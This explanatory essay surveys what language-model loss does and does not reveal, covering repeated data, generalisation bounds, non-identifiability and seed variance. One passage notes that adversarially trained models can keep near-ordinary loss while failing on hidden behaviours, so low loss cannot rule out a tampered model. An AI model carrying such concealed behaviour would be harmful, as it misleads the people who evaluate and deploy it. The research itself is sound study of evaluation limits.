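Training for one epoch was once unusual. OpenAI had trained its first GPT model for 100 epochs, and Google had trained BERT, another early language model, for 40. Komatsuzaki trained two networks with 45 million parameters for 65,000 steps each, one for ten epochs on 45 million tokens and the other for one epoch on 450 million. The one-epoch network matched the other's best loss after 20,000 steps, a speedup of 3.3 times. With a smaller model, the speedup was 1.9 times. Komatsuzaki saw no overfitting in one-epoch training, meaning that the test loss never started rising while the training loss kept falling.

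If one-epoch training causes hardly any overfitting, remedies against overfitting should be useless or harmful. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) tested this with dropout, a once-standard remedy that randomly switches off part of the network at each training step. They trained BERT and two other language models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models without dropout had the lowest held-out loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training still gave worse results than not using it. This evidence is indirect, since dropout could slow learning for other reasons, but it agrees with Komatsuzaki's earlier finding that dropout merely slowed one-epoch training.

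### OpenAI's held-out losses

These experiments used small models. For the largest models, the best public figures are OpenAI's losses on its own program code, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a 2026 model. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The code was held out of training, so the improvement cannot come from memorising it. The figures do not include training losses, so outsiders cannot compare those with the held-out losses.

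OpenAI's post lists four limits of loss as a measure. Companies use different training mixtures and test sets, so their losses are hard to compare. A loss does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also leaves out progress made after pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning, which makes models much more capable without improving their loss. As models approach the lowest possible loss, whose value is unknown, OpenAI expects the loss to fall more slowly and each small improvement to bring a larger gain in ability.

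The choice of test text matters too. OpenAI chose its own code because it relies most on that measure today, but it warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a new tokenizer can change the loss per token even if the model is equally good. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's tokenizer and test set for its MAI-2 Base model, which scored 0.819.

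Mowshowitz also noticed that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models became far more capable in that time, mostly through training after pretraining. The loss began to fall quickly again only with GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the faster fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

### The loss curve as a code length

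A model's losses on fresh batches also have a meaning in data compression. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a corpus in as few bits as possible. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network. The sender encodes the first batch using the network's probabilities, so that a text of probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. The receiver decodes the batch, and both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. Their networks therefore remain identical, and the sender encodes the second batch with the improved network.

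This method is called prequential coding. The length of the message is the sum of the losses on all the batches, which is the area under the training loss curve. Since the receiver cannot train on a batch before decoding it, each loss is measured before the model updates on that batch. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat these losses as estimates of test loss. They call this detail central to the method and warn that it could matter when training and test loss diverge.

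Suppose four batches of 1,000 tokens take 10, 6, 4 and 3.5 bits per token to encode. The message is 23,500 bits long. If the final model could encode the same 4,000 tokens at 3 bits each, they would take 12,000 bits. The difference of 11,500 bits roughly measures how much the model has learned. On a graph, it is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. Random digits give almost no area, because the loss never falls. A simple repeating pattern gives little, because the loss falls at once and then stays flat. Human text gives a large area, because the loss keeps falling for a long time.

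Finzi and colleagues stress that this is only an estimate of how much information the model contains. Both code lengths are upper limits on the lengths of the shortest possible descriptions, but their difference need not be an upper limit on the information in the model.

The full prequential message is much longer than a description of the model needs to be, because it also specifies every word of the corpus. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits the message's expected length into the entropy of the text and the sum of the KL divergences between the source and the model during training. For models with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the prequential message took more space than writing out all the parameters at 32 bits each.

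### Guarantees from short descriptions

The length of a model's description matters because it can limit overfitting. Once training is over, the final parameters depend on the whole corpus, so the final model's loss on that corpus may be lower than its loss on new text. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the difference. In its simplest form, for n independent training examples,

test loss ≤ training loss + Δ × √[(ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)]

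Here ℓ is the length of the model's description in bits, Δ is the range of possible losses, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. There are at most 2^ℓ descriptions of length ℓ. If ℓ is small compared with n, so few models have such short descriptions that none is likely to fit the training examples well by luck.

The condition is hard to meet. If a model's description has as many bits as there are examples, the second term is 0.59 × Δ, which is too large for the bound to be useful. If the examples have to be independent, they must be whole documents, and modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Earlier bounds of this type therefore worked only for models compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text.

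*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents. It compares the loss on each token with its expected value given the text before it. These differences have an expected value of zero whatever the earlier text was, and martingale theory, which covers such sequences, limits how far their average can stray from zero. The resulting bounds on the loss are lower than the loss from treating all tokens as equally likely, for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, whose 70 billion parameters were stored in two to four bits each.

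Lotfi and colleagues bound only the average loss a model would have if the source produced each next token again while the text before it stayed as it was in the corpus. Their bound does not cover contexts that are missing from the corpus, which include most users' prompts. They argue that a model still cannot do well on this measure by memorising the corpus, because the next token remains quite uncertain even after a long context. In GPT-2 models of different sizes, an approximation of the measure had a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks.

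In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the bound for compute-optimal models, which have the size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Such models train on about 20 tokens per parameter. The bound depends on the number of parameters per token, on how much the loss varies between tokens, and on how much worse the model becomes when its parameters are stored in fewer bits. The first quantity stays the same as models grow and the other two fall, so the bound on the gap shrinks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three bits per parameter, it is still about 1.8 nats per token, almost as large as the training loss of about 2. The real gap in models trained for few epochs is far smaller.

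Qiu and colleagues get a tighter bound from a shorter description. In their method, a student network generates candidate texts, a teacher network trained on real text selects the one the student trains on, and the description records only that candidate's number. When the student already resembles the teacher, the number takes very few bits, roughly the KL divergence between the two networks. Compute-optimal students need around one bit per parameter, and larger models need fewer bits per parameter than smaller ones. But the bound applies to the student, not to the teacher trained on the real corpus.

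When Qiu and colleagues trained for several epochs on 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the description of the student grew so much that the bound was best after about one epoch. Held-out loss often keeps improving for several more epochs, so the method underestimates the benefit of repeating text.

### Training on the same text again

In the second epoch, the derivation fails at its second step because the parameters depend on the next batch, which the model has already trained on. The training loss therefore underestimates the source loss, and the gradient leads towards copying the corpus instead of matching the source. Held-out loss remains unbiased as long as developers do not also use the held-out text to choose between models.

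None of this determines how much repetition harms the model, and for image recognition the harm can be small. In *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) trained pairs of identical networks for the same number of steps. One network in each pair went through 50,000 images 100 times, while the other went through 5 million images once. The images were artificial because no collection of similar real ones was large enough. The two networks had close test errors, even when the network that saw repeated images did far better on those images than on new ones. Across 500 random network designs, the difference was often within 3%.

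On this view, a network that learns quickly from fresh data will also generalise well from repeated data. But Nakkiran and colleagues stopped training once the error on the repeated images fell to 1%. They also measured error by the probability given to wrong labels, which cannot exceed 1. A language model's loss has no upper limit, so a few very confident mistakes can raise it greatly.

For language models, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb in 2023: up to about four epochs are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. In their formula, each further epoch adds less than the one before. With U unique tokens and R extra epochs after the first, the corpus is worth

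U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

fresh tokens, where R\* is a constant that experimenters fit to their runs. Lovelace and colleagues obtained R\* = 7.75 from their own runs. With this value, four epochs are worth 3.5 epochs of fresh text, and no number of epochs is worth more than 8.75.

The formula cannot describe overfitting, because it never allows more training to raise the loss. Lovelace and colleagues therefore go back to the Chinchilla law, count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and add an explicit penalty. Its simplest version is

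P × R × N/U

with P = 0.023, so that the penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per unique token. This single added constant explains 95% of the variation in loss among their runs with repeated text, compared with 58% for the older formula. A version with four constants, in which each extra epoch does more damage than the last, explains 99%. For 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, it gives these values in nats:

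| Epochs | Data term | Overfitting penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 |

Repeating the data a few times does almost no harm. Eight epochs are still better than four, but sixteen are worse than four because the harm from repetition outweighs the gains made after the fourth.

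Lovelace and colleagues also tested whether the formula leads to better decisions. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the original Chinchilla law gives a model with 700 million parameters and ten epochs as the best choice. Muennighoff's formula gives 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and the new one gives 2.2 billion and three. When they trained all three models, the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) was 20.4, 19.3 and 17.7, so the largest model, trained for the fewest epochs, was the best.

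Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated text more directly. If a model trained twice on 1 billion tokens ends with the loss that 1.9 billion fresh tokens would have given it, each repeated token was worth 0.9 fresh tokens. In their runs, each token in a second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens at every model size and training length. With eight epochs, the average value of a repeated token depended heavily on the length of training. It was about 0.65 fresh tokens when the model trained on 300 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, and zero or less when it trained on 5.

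They also found a simple formula for the cost of replacing fresh text by repeated text:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = extra epochs / unique tokens per parameter

The extra loss is measured in bits per byte, which does not depend on how a tokenizer splits the text. If a model trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total over four epochs, there are 5 unique tokens per parameter, z is 3/5, and the extra loss is about 0.01. With the same total over sixteen epochs, z is 12 and the extra loss is 0.29. The four-epoch rule is therefore about right for compute-optimal training, but it does not apply universally.

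The best number of epochs for a fixed corpus depends on the size of the model. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion tokens. A model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest held-out loss after 15.3 epochs, and one with 2 billion reached it after only 3.6. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 when larger models were given proportionally more unique text from the web. The kind of text matters too. After 16 epochs on program code, a small model's loss was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while on books it had not risen.

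These numbers also depend on the training method. The model with 2 billion parameters had one unique token for every two parameters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the same ratio in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, with 150 million parameters and 75 million tokens. Their model reached its lowest held-out loss only at epoch 16, after which the loss rose steadily. The two studies used different optimisers, learning rates and amounts of weight decay, so the result of one may not hold in the other's setting.

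Methods that reduce overfitting become useful again when text repeats. Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of the input tokens with random ones but trained the model to predict the original text. The lowest loss then came at epoch 28 and fell from 4.015 to 3.841. Replacing fewer tokens and making two other changes, including training on some texts in reverse, lowered it to 3.805. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduces the overfitting penalty by about 70% but raises the loss when all the text is fresh.

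Another experiment by Chai and Xiong shows that a small gap between training loss and test loss does not guarantee a low test loss. They kept the model, the text and the number of epochs the same and changed only the order of training. In some runs, the model went through the whole corpus before starting again. In others, it trained on each section several times in a row before moving on to the next. The second order nearly closed the gap, but it raised the test loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

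## Does a low loss settle how a model behaves on every prompt?

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that, even with unlimited fresh text and a network of any size, several models could reach the lowest possible held-out loss, the entropy of the source, and still behave differently on some prompts. They call this situation the saturation regime, a term that Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*.

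Much of deep learning theory instead studies the interpolation regime, in which many parameter settings fit the training data perfectly but only some predict new data well. In the saturation regime, they all predict new data from the source perfectly, so any remaining differences lie in behaviour that the loss doesn't measure. Reizinger and colleagues describe three kinds of non-identifiability, meaning that unlimited data would not reveal the property in question. Functional non-identifiability concerns prompts of probability zero, ε-non-identifiability concerns very rare prompts, and parameter non-identifiability affects what happens when training continues on other data.

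### Prompts the source never produces

The KL divergence weights each text by its probability under the source, so texts that begin with a prompt the source never produces get zero weight. A model could continue such a prompt in any way without changing its loss.

Reizinger and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial language of two symbols. A valid string is a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as aabb or aaabbb. Valid strings therefore obey two rules: they contain as many a's as b's, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa already breaks the second rule, so no continuation can make it valid. A model can still obey the first rule by adding bb, which makes three of each letter. They call this "rule extrapolation".

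They trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, on all valid strings of up to 256 symbols. They then gave it eight-symbol prompts that no valid string begins with, of which there are 251 among the 256 possible. Over 20 training runs with different random seeds, the models balanced the a's and b's in an average of 43.7% of cases, with single runs ranging from 34% to 63%. Before training, the figure was zero.

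Two further sets of models received extra training on impossible prompts. The adversarial completions left one symbol too many, while the helpful ones balanced the numbers. The extra loss applied only to the completions, so the models did not learn to expect the prompts.

| Training | Held-out loss | Completions with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% |
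| Helpful | 0.0199 | 83% |

Reizinger and colleagues treat these losses as equal, which is only roughly true. The adversarial models' losses are within one standard deviation of the ordinary models', but the helpful models' are about one and a half below. The models with lower loss also followed the rule more often, so the loss could reflect the difference in rule-following. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on this experiment, though. The most informative result is that the ordinary models followed the rule 43.7% of the time on impossible prompts, far more often than untrained models did, although ordinary training doesn't reward or punish any continuation of those prompts. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias.

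### What a hidden difference costs on rare prompts

Models whose loss is very close to the minimum can still differ greatly on rare prompts. The web contains typing errors, pasted passwords and gibberish, so perhaps every string has some probability under a real source. Only one distribution would then have the lowest possible loss, but no trained model reaches that minimum exactly.

The chain rule gives the cost of such a difference. Take a model that matches the source everywhere except after a certain set of prompts. Let d be the probability that a text from the source begins with one of them, and let D be the average KL divergence between the source's continuations and the model's after these prompts. Every other term of the sum is zero, so

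KL(source‖model) = d × D

With d = 10⁻⁹ and D = 20 nats, the error adds only 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per text to the expected loss. Yet a divergence of 20 nats is a very large error, since the model typically gives the source's continuation about one 500-millionth of its true probability.

An ordinary evaluation is very unlikely to find this difference. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) measured loss on 5 million held-out documents in its scaling experiments. Two models that differ only after the rare prompts would get exactly the same loss on a test set of that size unless it contained one of those prompts. It would have a 0.5% chance of containing one, and would need about 700 million documents for a 50% chance.

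Models that also differ in other ways are even harder to tell apart by their loss. If the loss per token varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the average over 5 million documents has a sampling error of about 0.0002 nats, which is 10,000 times the hidden difference's effect on the loss.

The probability d is measured on the source distribution, and a prompt that is rare there may be common in use. For example, a developer can put the same system prompt in front of every conversation, even if nothing like it occurs in the training text. If 1% of users' requests fall into the class where the model is wrong by 20 nats, the average error in deployment is 0.2 nats, ten million times the error on the source.

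By the same formula, a low loss does limit the error on each part of the source. If a model's average error is 0.01 nats per token, its error on any part is at most 0.01 divided by that part's share of the tokens.

| Share of the source's tokens | Largest possible average error there |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 nats per token |
| 1% | 1 nat per token |
| 0.1% | 10 nats per token |
| One in a million | 10,000 nats per token |

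A program that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens has an average error of at most 11.5 nats per token. The guarantee is therefore weaker than this for anything that makes up much less than a thousandth of the source.

### A model that cannot learn from examples

Reizinger and colleagues call a property of a distribution ε-non-identifiable if another distribution lacks the property even though the KL divergence between the two is at most some small ε. Their main example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", a model with this ability should follow the next name with "was" and a nationality.

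In 2022 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proved that a perfect predictor of an idealised source can do this once the prompt contains enough examples. The source picks a hidden topic and then generates text with a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a token from each. For any ε above zero and any large enough number of examples, Reizinger and colleagues construct a distribution that lies within ε of this source but gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

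1. Copy the source's probabilities for every text that does not consist of a list of n examples, separated by a special delimiter token, and a new question with its answer.
2. For the texts that do, find the two most probable answers to the new question and shift probability between them until the runner-up is slightly ahead. Probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 might become 0.449 and 0.451.
3. Bound the cost. The divergence after such a prompt is at most about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The total cost is at most this number times the probability that the source produces a list of this form.
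4. Increase n. Each further example needs another delimiter in exactly the right place, so the probability of the whole list shrinks exponentially and the cost eventually falls below ε.

If a delimiter appears in the right place at most half the time, 30 examples are enough to bring the added loss below 10⁻⁹ nats.

A distribution built this way gives wrong answers only for prompts with one particular number of examples. The same arithmetic would allow a distribution that also fails for every larger number, because the increases in loss form a geometric series with a small sum. The proof does not show that training would lead to such a model. Reizinger and colleagues point out that even small transformers learn from examples in practice, at losses that are only close to the minimum. They conclude that something other than the loss must explain this ability.

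### Identical outputs, different parameters

Two models can return the same probabilities for every possible prompt and still have different parameters. The difference matters when developers train the models further, as they do with every assistant.

Two networks that give the same output for every input can respond very differently to further training. For example, a network with only two parameters, u and v, might multiply its input by u × v. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then give the same output for every input. If further training takes one gradient step of size 0.01 to lower the output for an input of 1, the gradient for each parameter equals the other parameter. The step moves (1, 1) to (0.99, 0.99), which lowers the output from 1 to about 0.98. It moves (10, 0.1) to (9.999, 0), which makes the output 0 for every input.

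Liu and colleagues looked for differences of this kind in real networks, using artificial text because its entropy can be calculated. Their models filled in hidden tokens, as BERT does, instead of predicting the next one. In most tests, they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. Some of the text came from a randomly generated grammar with an entropy of 3.196 nats, and the classifier had to identify a grammatical category in each sentence.

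| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial training kept the pretraining loss low while making the activations less useful to the classifier. For the last row, Liu and colleagues gave the classifier the exact probabilities of the hidden tokens instead of activations. These probabilities achieve a perfect loss but gave the worst results, so the activations of an ordinary network contain useful information that its correct output does not. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) gives an example of two models with a small KL divergence between their output distributions but highly dissimilar activations.

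Larger networks also did better at almost the same loss. On the artificial grammar, accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5% as network size increased. Reizinger and colleagues appear to cite this result as a difference of 10% "after fine-tuning", but fine-tuning would have changed the network's own parameters.

Two later studies did fine-tune language models, and found cases in which the model with the lower pretraining loss performed worse afterwards. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained the same 1-billion-parameter network with different amounts of weight decay. The default amount gave a held-out loss of 2.609, and two larger amounts gave 2.621 and 2.706. After fine-tuning on six kinds of reasoning problem, both higher-loss models did noticeably better than the default one. Across all their models, a lower loss still tended to go with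 better results, but the evidence for this is limited because no group contained more than ten models.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction tuning it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions. These versions came from a single run whose learning rate kept changing, which could have affected the comparison. They removed this complication in experiments with much smaller models and found that the same amount of random noise in the parameters still did more damage after longer pretraining. They did not see the problem in a model with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

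Both studies show that pretraining loss can mislead a developer who is choosing a model to train further. Neither compares models with identical outputs, so neither is a pure case of parameter non-identifiability.

### One wrong token in a long text

Loss averages over the tokens within a text as well as over texts, so a single wrong token can ruin an answer while hardly affecting the average. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that such errors must exist for a large class of transformers. In the paper's example, the model receives a string of zeros and ones followed by a stop symbol and must copy the string exactly.

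The proof relies on a continuity theorem from *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). The theorem applies to compact transformers, in which the numbers that encode a token's position stay within fixed limits however long the text is. Most position encodings in common use meet this condition. For any tolerance, there is some fraction of the tokens that one can change without moving any output probability by more than that tolerance, as long as the last token stays the same. The fraction depends on the model but not on the length of the text.

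Suppose a compact transformer confidently copies every prefix of an infinite string, such as one made only of zeros. Now suppose we flip one bit in a prefix so long that a single bit is less than the permitted fraction of it.

1. By continuity, the model's probabilities for the altered string are almost the same as for the original.
2. The model was confident about every bit of the original, so its most probable output is still the original string.
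3. That output is wrong at the flipped bit, so the model fails to copy the altered string.
4. The flipped bit adds one large loss, but the average divides it by the length of the string.

If the model gives each bit of the original a probability of 0.999 and does not react to the change, its loss on the flipped bit is 6.9 nats. Its average loss on the altered string is then 0.07 nats for 100 bits, 0.008 for 1,000 and 0.0017 for 10,000, compared with 0.001 on the original. If the model copies the original with complete certainty, its average loss on the altered string tends to zero as the length grows, even though the model never copies the altered string correctly.

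This version of the theorem assumes that the model always outputs the most probable token. With random sampling, the same failure is very likely if the model is confident enough to copy the original reliably and the string is long enough that, by continuity, the model's probabilities barely change.

The theorem does not give the length at which failures begin, and for a particular model this could be longer than any text it will process. Veličković and colleagues therefore tested a small transformer trained to copy and Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. They compared strings of 0s with strings that ended in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the average losses on the two kinds of string moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

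Pasten and colleagues gave several language models a string of 190 zeros and changed one of the zeros at random. In 100 trials per model, the predicted next token never changed. This is a weak test of the theorem, because zero is a sensible guess after a string of almost all zeros. The models became more sensitive to such changes when attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from earlier tokens, was modified to depend on the length of the text. This fits the theory, since the theorem does not cover models with that modification.

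### Looking at the tail instead of the average

Because the loss is an average, it can hide some errors that other measures detect. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looks at the share of source texts to which a model gives at most 1/N of their true probability. This share matters for best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N responses and keeps the one that scores best. If good responses are N times rarer under the model than they should be, N draws may not include any.

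In experiments on finding paths through graphs, the KL divergence fell steadily during training, but this share sometimes got worse. For large N, this share predicted the success of best-of-N sampling better than the KL divergence did. A model with a lower loss could even succeed less often.

The loss can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a sample of 500 draws does not contain it. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives the event zero probability, so its KL divergence is infinite even though it is badly wrong about only 0.1% of outcomes. Chen and colleagues prove that next-token training can achieve good coverage of the source long before the divergence over whole texts becomes small, and that longer texts need not slow this down. Their guarantee allows failures on a small share of the source, so it does not rule out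 bad behaviour on rare prompts.

### When perplexity selects the less accurate model

Averaging is not the only problem, because even on questions with a one-token answer, loss rewards a mixture of accuracy and well-judged confidence. Veličković and colleagues analyse a model that answers yes-or-no questions, is right with frequency a, and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. Its loss is

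−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.69 |

A developer who selects by loss would choose the model that is right 70% of the time over the one that is right 90% of the time with 99.9% confidence. Each mistake at that confidence adds 6.9 nats to the total loss, so a model this confident needs an accuracy of just over 91% to achieve a lower loss than the less accurate one.

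Underconfident models can cause the opposite mistake. A model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has a loss of 0.55. If its confidence rises to 80% while its accuracy falls to 80%, its loss still improves to 0.50.

If every model's confidence matched its accuracy, the model with the lowest loss would always be the most accurate. A model with lower loss can therefore be less accurate only when calibration is poor, and a model that is well calibrated on the source data may be poorly calibrated elsewhere. Veličković and colleagues demonstrated this with the parity task, which is to decide whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the same lengths, loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so copies with lower loss tended to be more accurate. On strings of 128 bits,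 the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest losses. The model was small and parity is known to be difficult for transformers, so this result doesn't establish how common the problem is.

### How far the success of real models answers the argument

The loss weights each text by its probability under the source, so it does not measure how a model continues a prompt that has zero probability under the source. This is true even when the model itself gives the prompt some probability. Real language models give every text some probability, because the function that produces their probabilities never returns exactly zero.

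The objection holds if the source gives every text a nonzero probability. Then only one distribution has the lowest loss, so functional non-identifiability disappears. Nobody can check this assumption, because the source is a hypothetical process. Even if the assumption is true, a difference on rare prompts still adds only d × D to the loss, and different parameters can still compute the same probabilities.

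A better objection is that lower loss has in practice come with broader ability. Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text, and found that improvements in held-out loss carried over to other benchmarks across these settings. Han and colleagues' models mostly followed the same pattern, as did OpenAI's much larger models, which improved at mathematics as their loss on code fell.

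Non-identifiability alone gives no reason to expect loss to correlate with benchmark performance. If models with the same loss usually differed as much as the theory allows, loss would be a poor guide to performance on benchmarks. The correlation is therefore good evidence that, of the models that fit the source well, ordinary training does not produce an arbitrary one. This is consistent with the view of Reizinger and colleagues, who argue that the useful abilities of language models come from inductive bias and that researchers should study it directly.

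But the correlation covers only abilities that someone has measured, and a benchmark tests few of the prompts a model might receive. It also comes from models trained in the ordinary way. The adversarial models of Reizinger and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues had nearly ordinary losses, even though they were trained to fail at something the loss does not measure. A company that gets a model from a stranger therefore cannot use a low loss to rule out that the model was trained this way.

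## How much do models differ when the same training is repeated?

Training on the same corpus again is the most direct way to find out how much of a model's behaviour the corpus leaves undetermined. Researchers keep the data, network design and training settings the same and change only the random seed, a number that determines the parameters' starting values and usually the order of the texts. If the models predict held-out text equally well but behave differently on other inputs, the data and training settings did not determine that behaviour.

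### Underspecified pipelines

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) turned such reruns into a general test in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

One of their simplest examples is an epidemic forecast. The forecasting model has two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease, and the number of days D that person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1. But at the peak of the epidemic, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and only 1.5% in the second.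 Fitting the model to early data may produce either pair, depending on the starting values.

Nobody can list every large network that fits the data equally well, so D'Amour and colleagues produce a few by repeating the training. They check that these models perform equally well on ordinary held-out data, then run stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a specific behaviour. They look at how much the stress-test results vary, whether held-out performance predicts them, and whether the models differ systematically or only by chance.

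They applied this method to a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies' scores varied more on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 photographs of the standard test set, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave probabilities about as reliable as each other's for every familiar camera, but not for the new one.

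They also pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models' ratings correlated with people's ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. The stress test measured whether a model rated a sentence about someone in a given profession, such as a doctor, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. Across the models, the correlation between these differences in rating and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A model's score on the main task poorly predicted where it fell in this range.

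McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a wider spread. They fine-tuned one pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On new examples from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs in which the subject and object swap places. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the two sentences share their words will answer that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

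### Fifty Pythia models

Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, is the main public source of repeated training runs for models that, unlike BERT, predict the next token. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs, bringing the total to ten for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. The seed changes both the starting values of the model's parameters and how documents are combined into batches.

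Average accuracy was similar across the ten runs of each size. Only two of the 50 models fell more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size on any of the tasks examined. Both had 410 million parameters and had gone through loss spikes (sudden jumps in the training loss). Their parameter statistics deviated from the usual pattern long before their scores dropped. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from such statistics.

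Models with similar accuracy still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree. On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training. If chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%, two models with a kappa of 0.5 choose the same option 62.5% of the time. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, after only 1,000 training steps. They suspect that all the models were choosing the same wrong answers at that point.

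Average scores are stable in larger models too. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each, changing the starting values but not the order of the text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, the models averaged 70.1%, and scores typically varied between runs by 0.2 percentage points. On a test of 164 programming problems, the variation was 1.1 points. Scores on small tests tend to vary more. The Pythia results show that models with equal averages can get different questions right.

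### Runs that diverge while they improve

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' probabilities directly. They took five Pythia runs of each size and calculated the average KL divergence between pairs of runs on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They found that the divergence went through four phases during training.

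| Training steps | Divergence between runs | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing: all tokens are about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | How common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | To use the preceding text |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly, and faster in larger models | To pick up patterns from earlier in the text |

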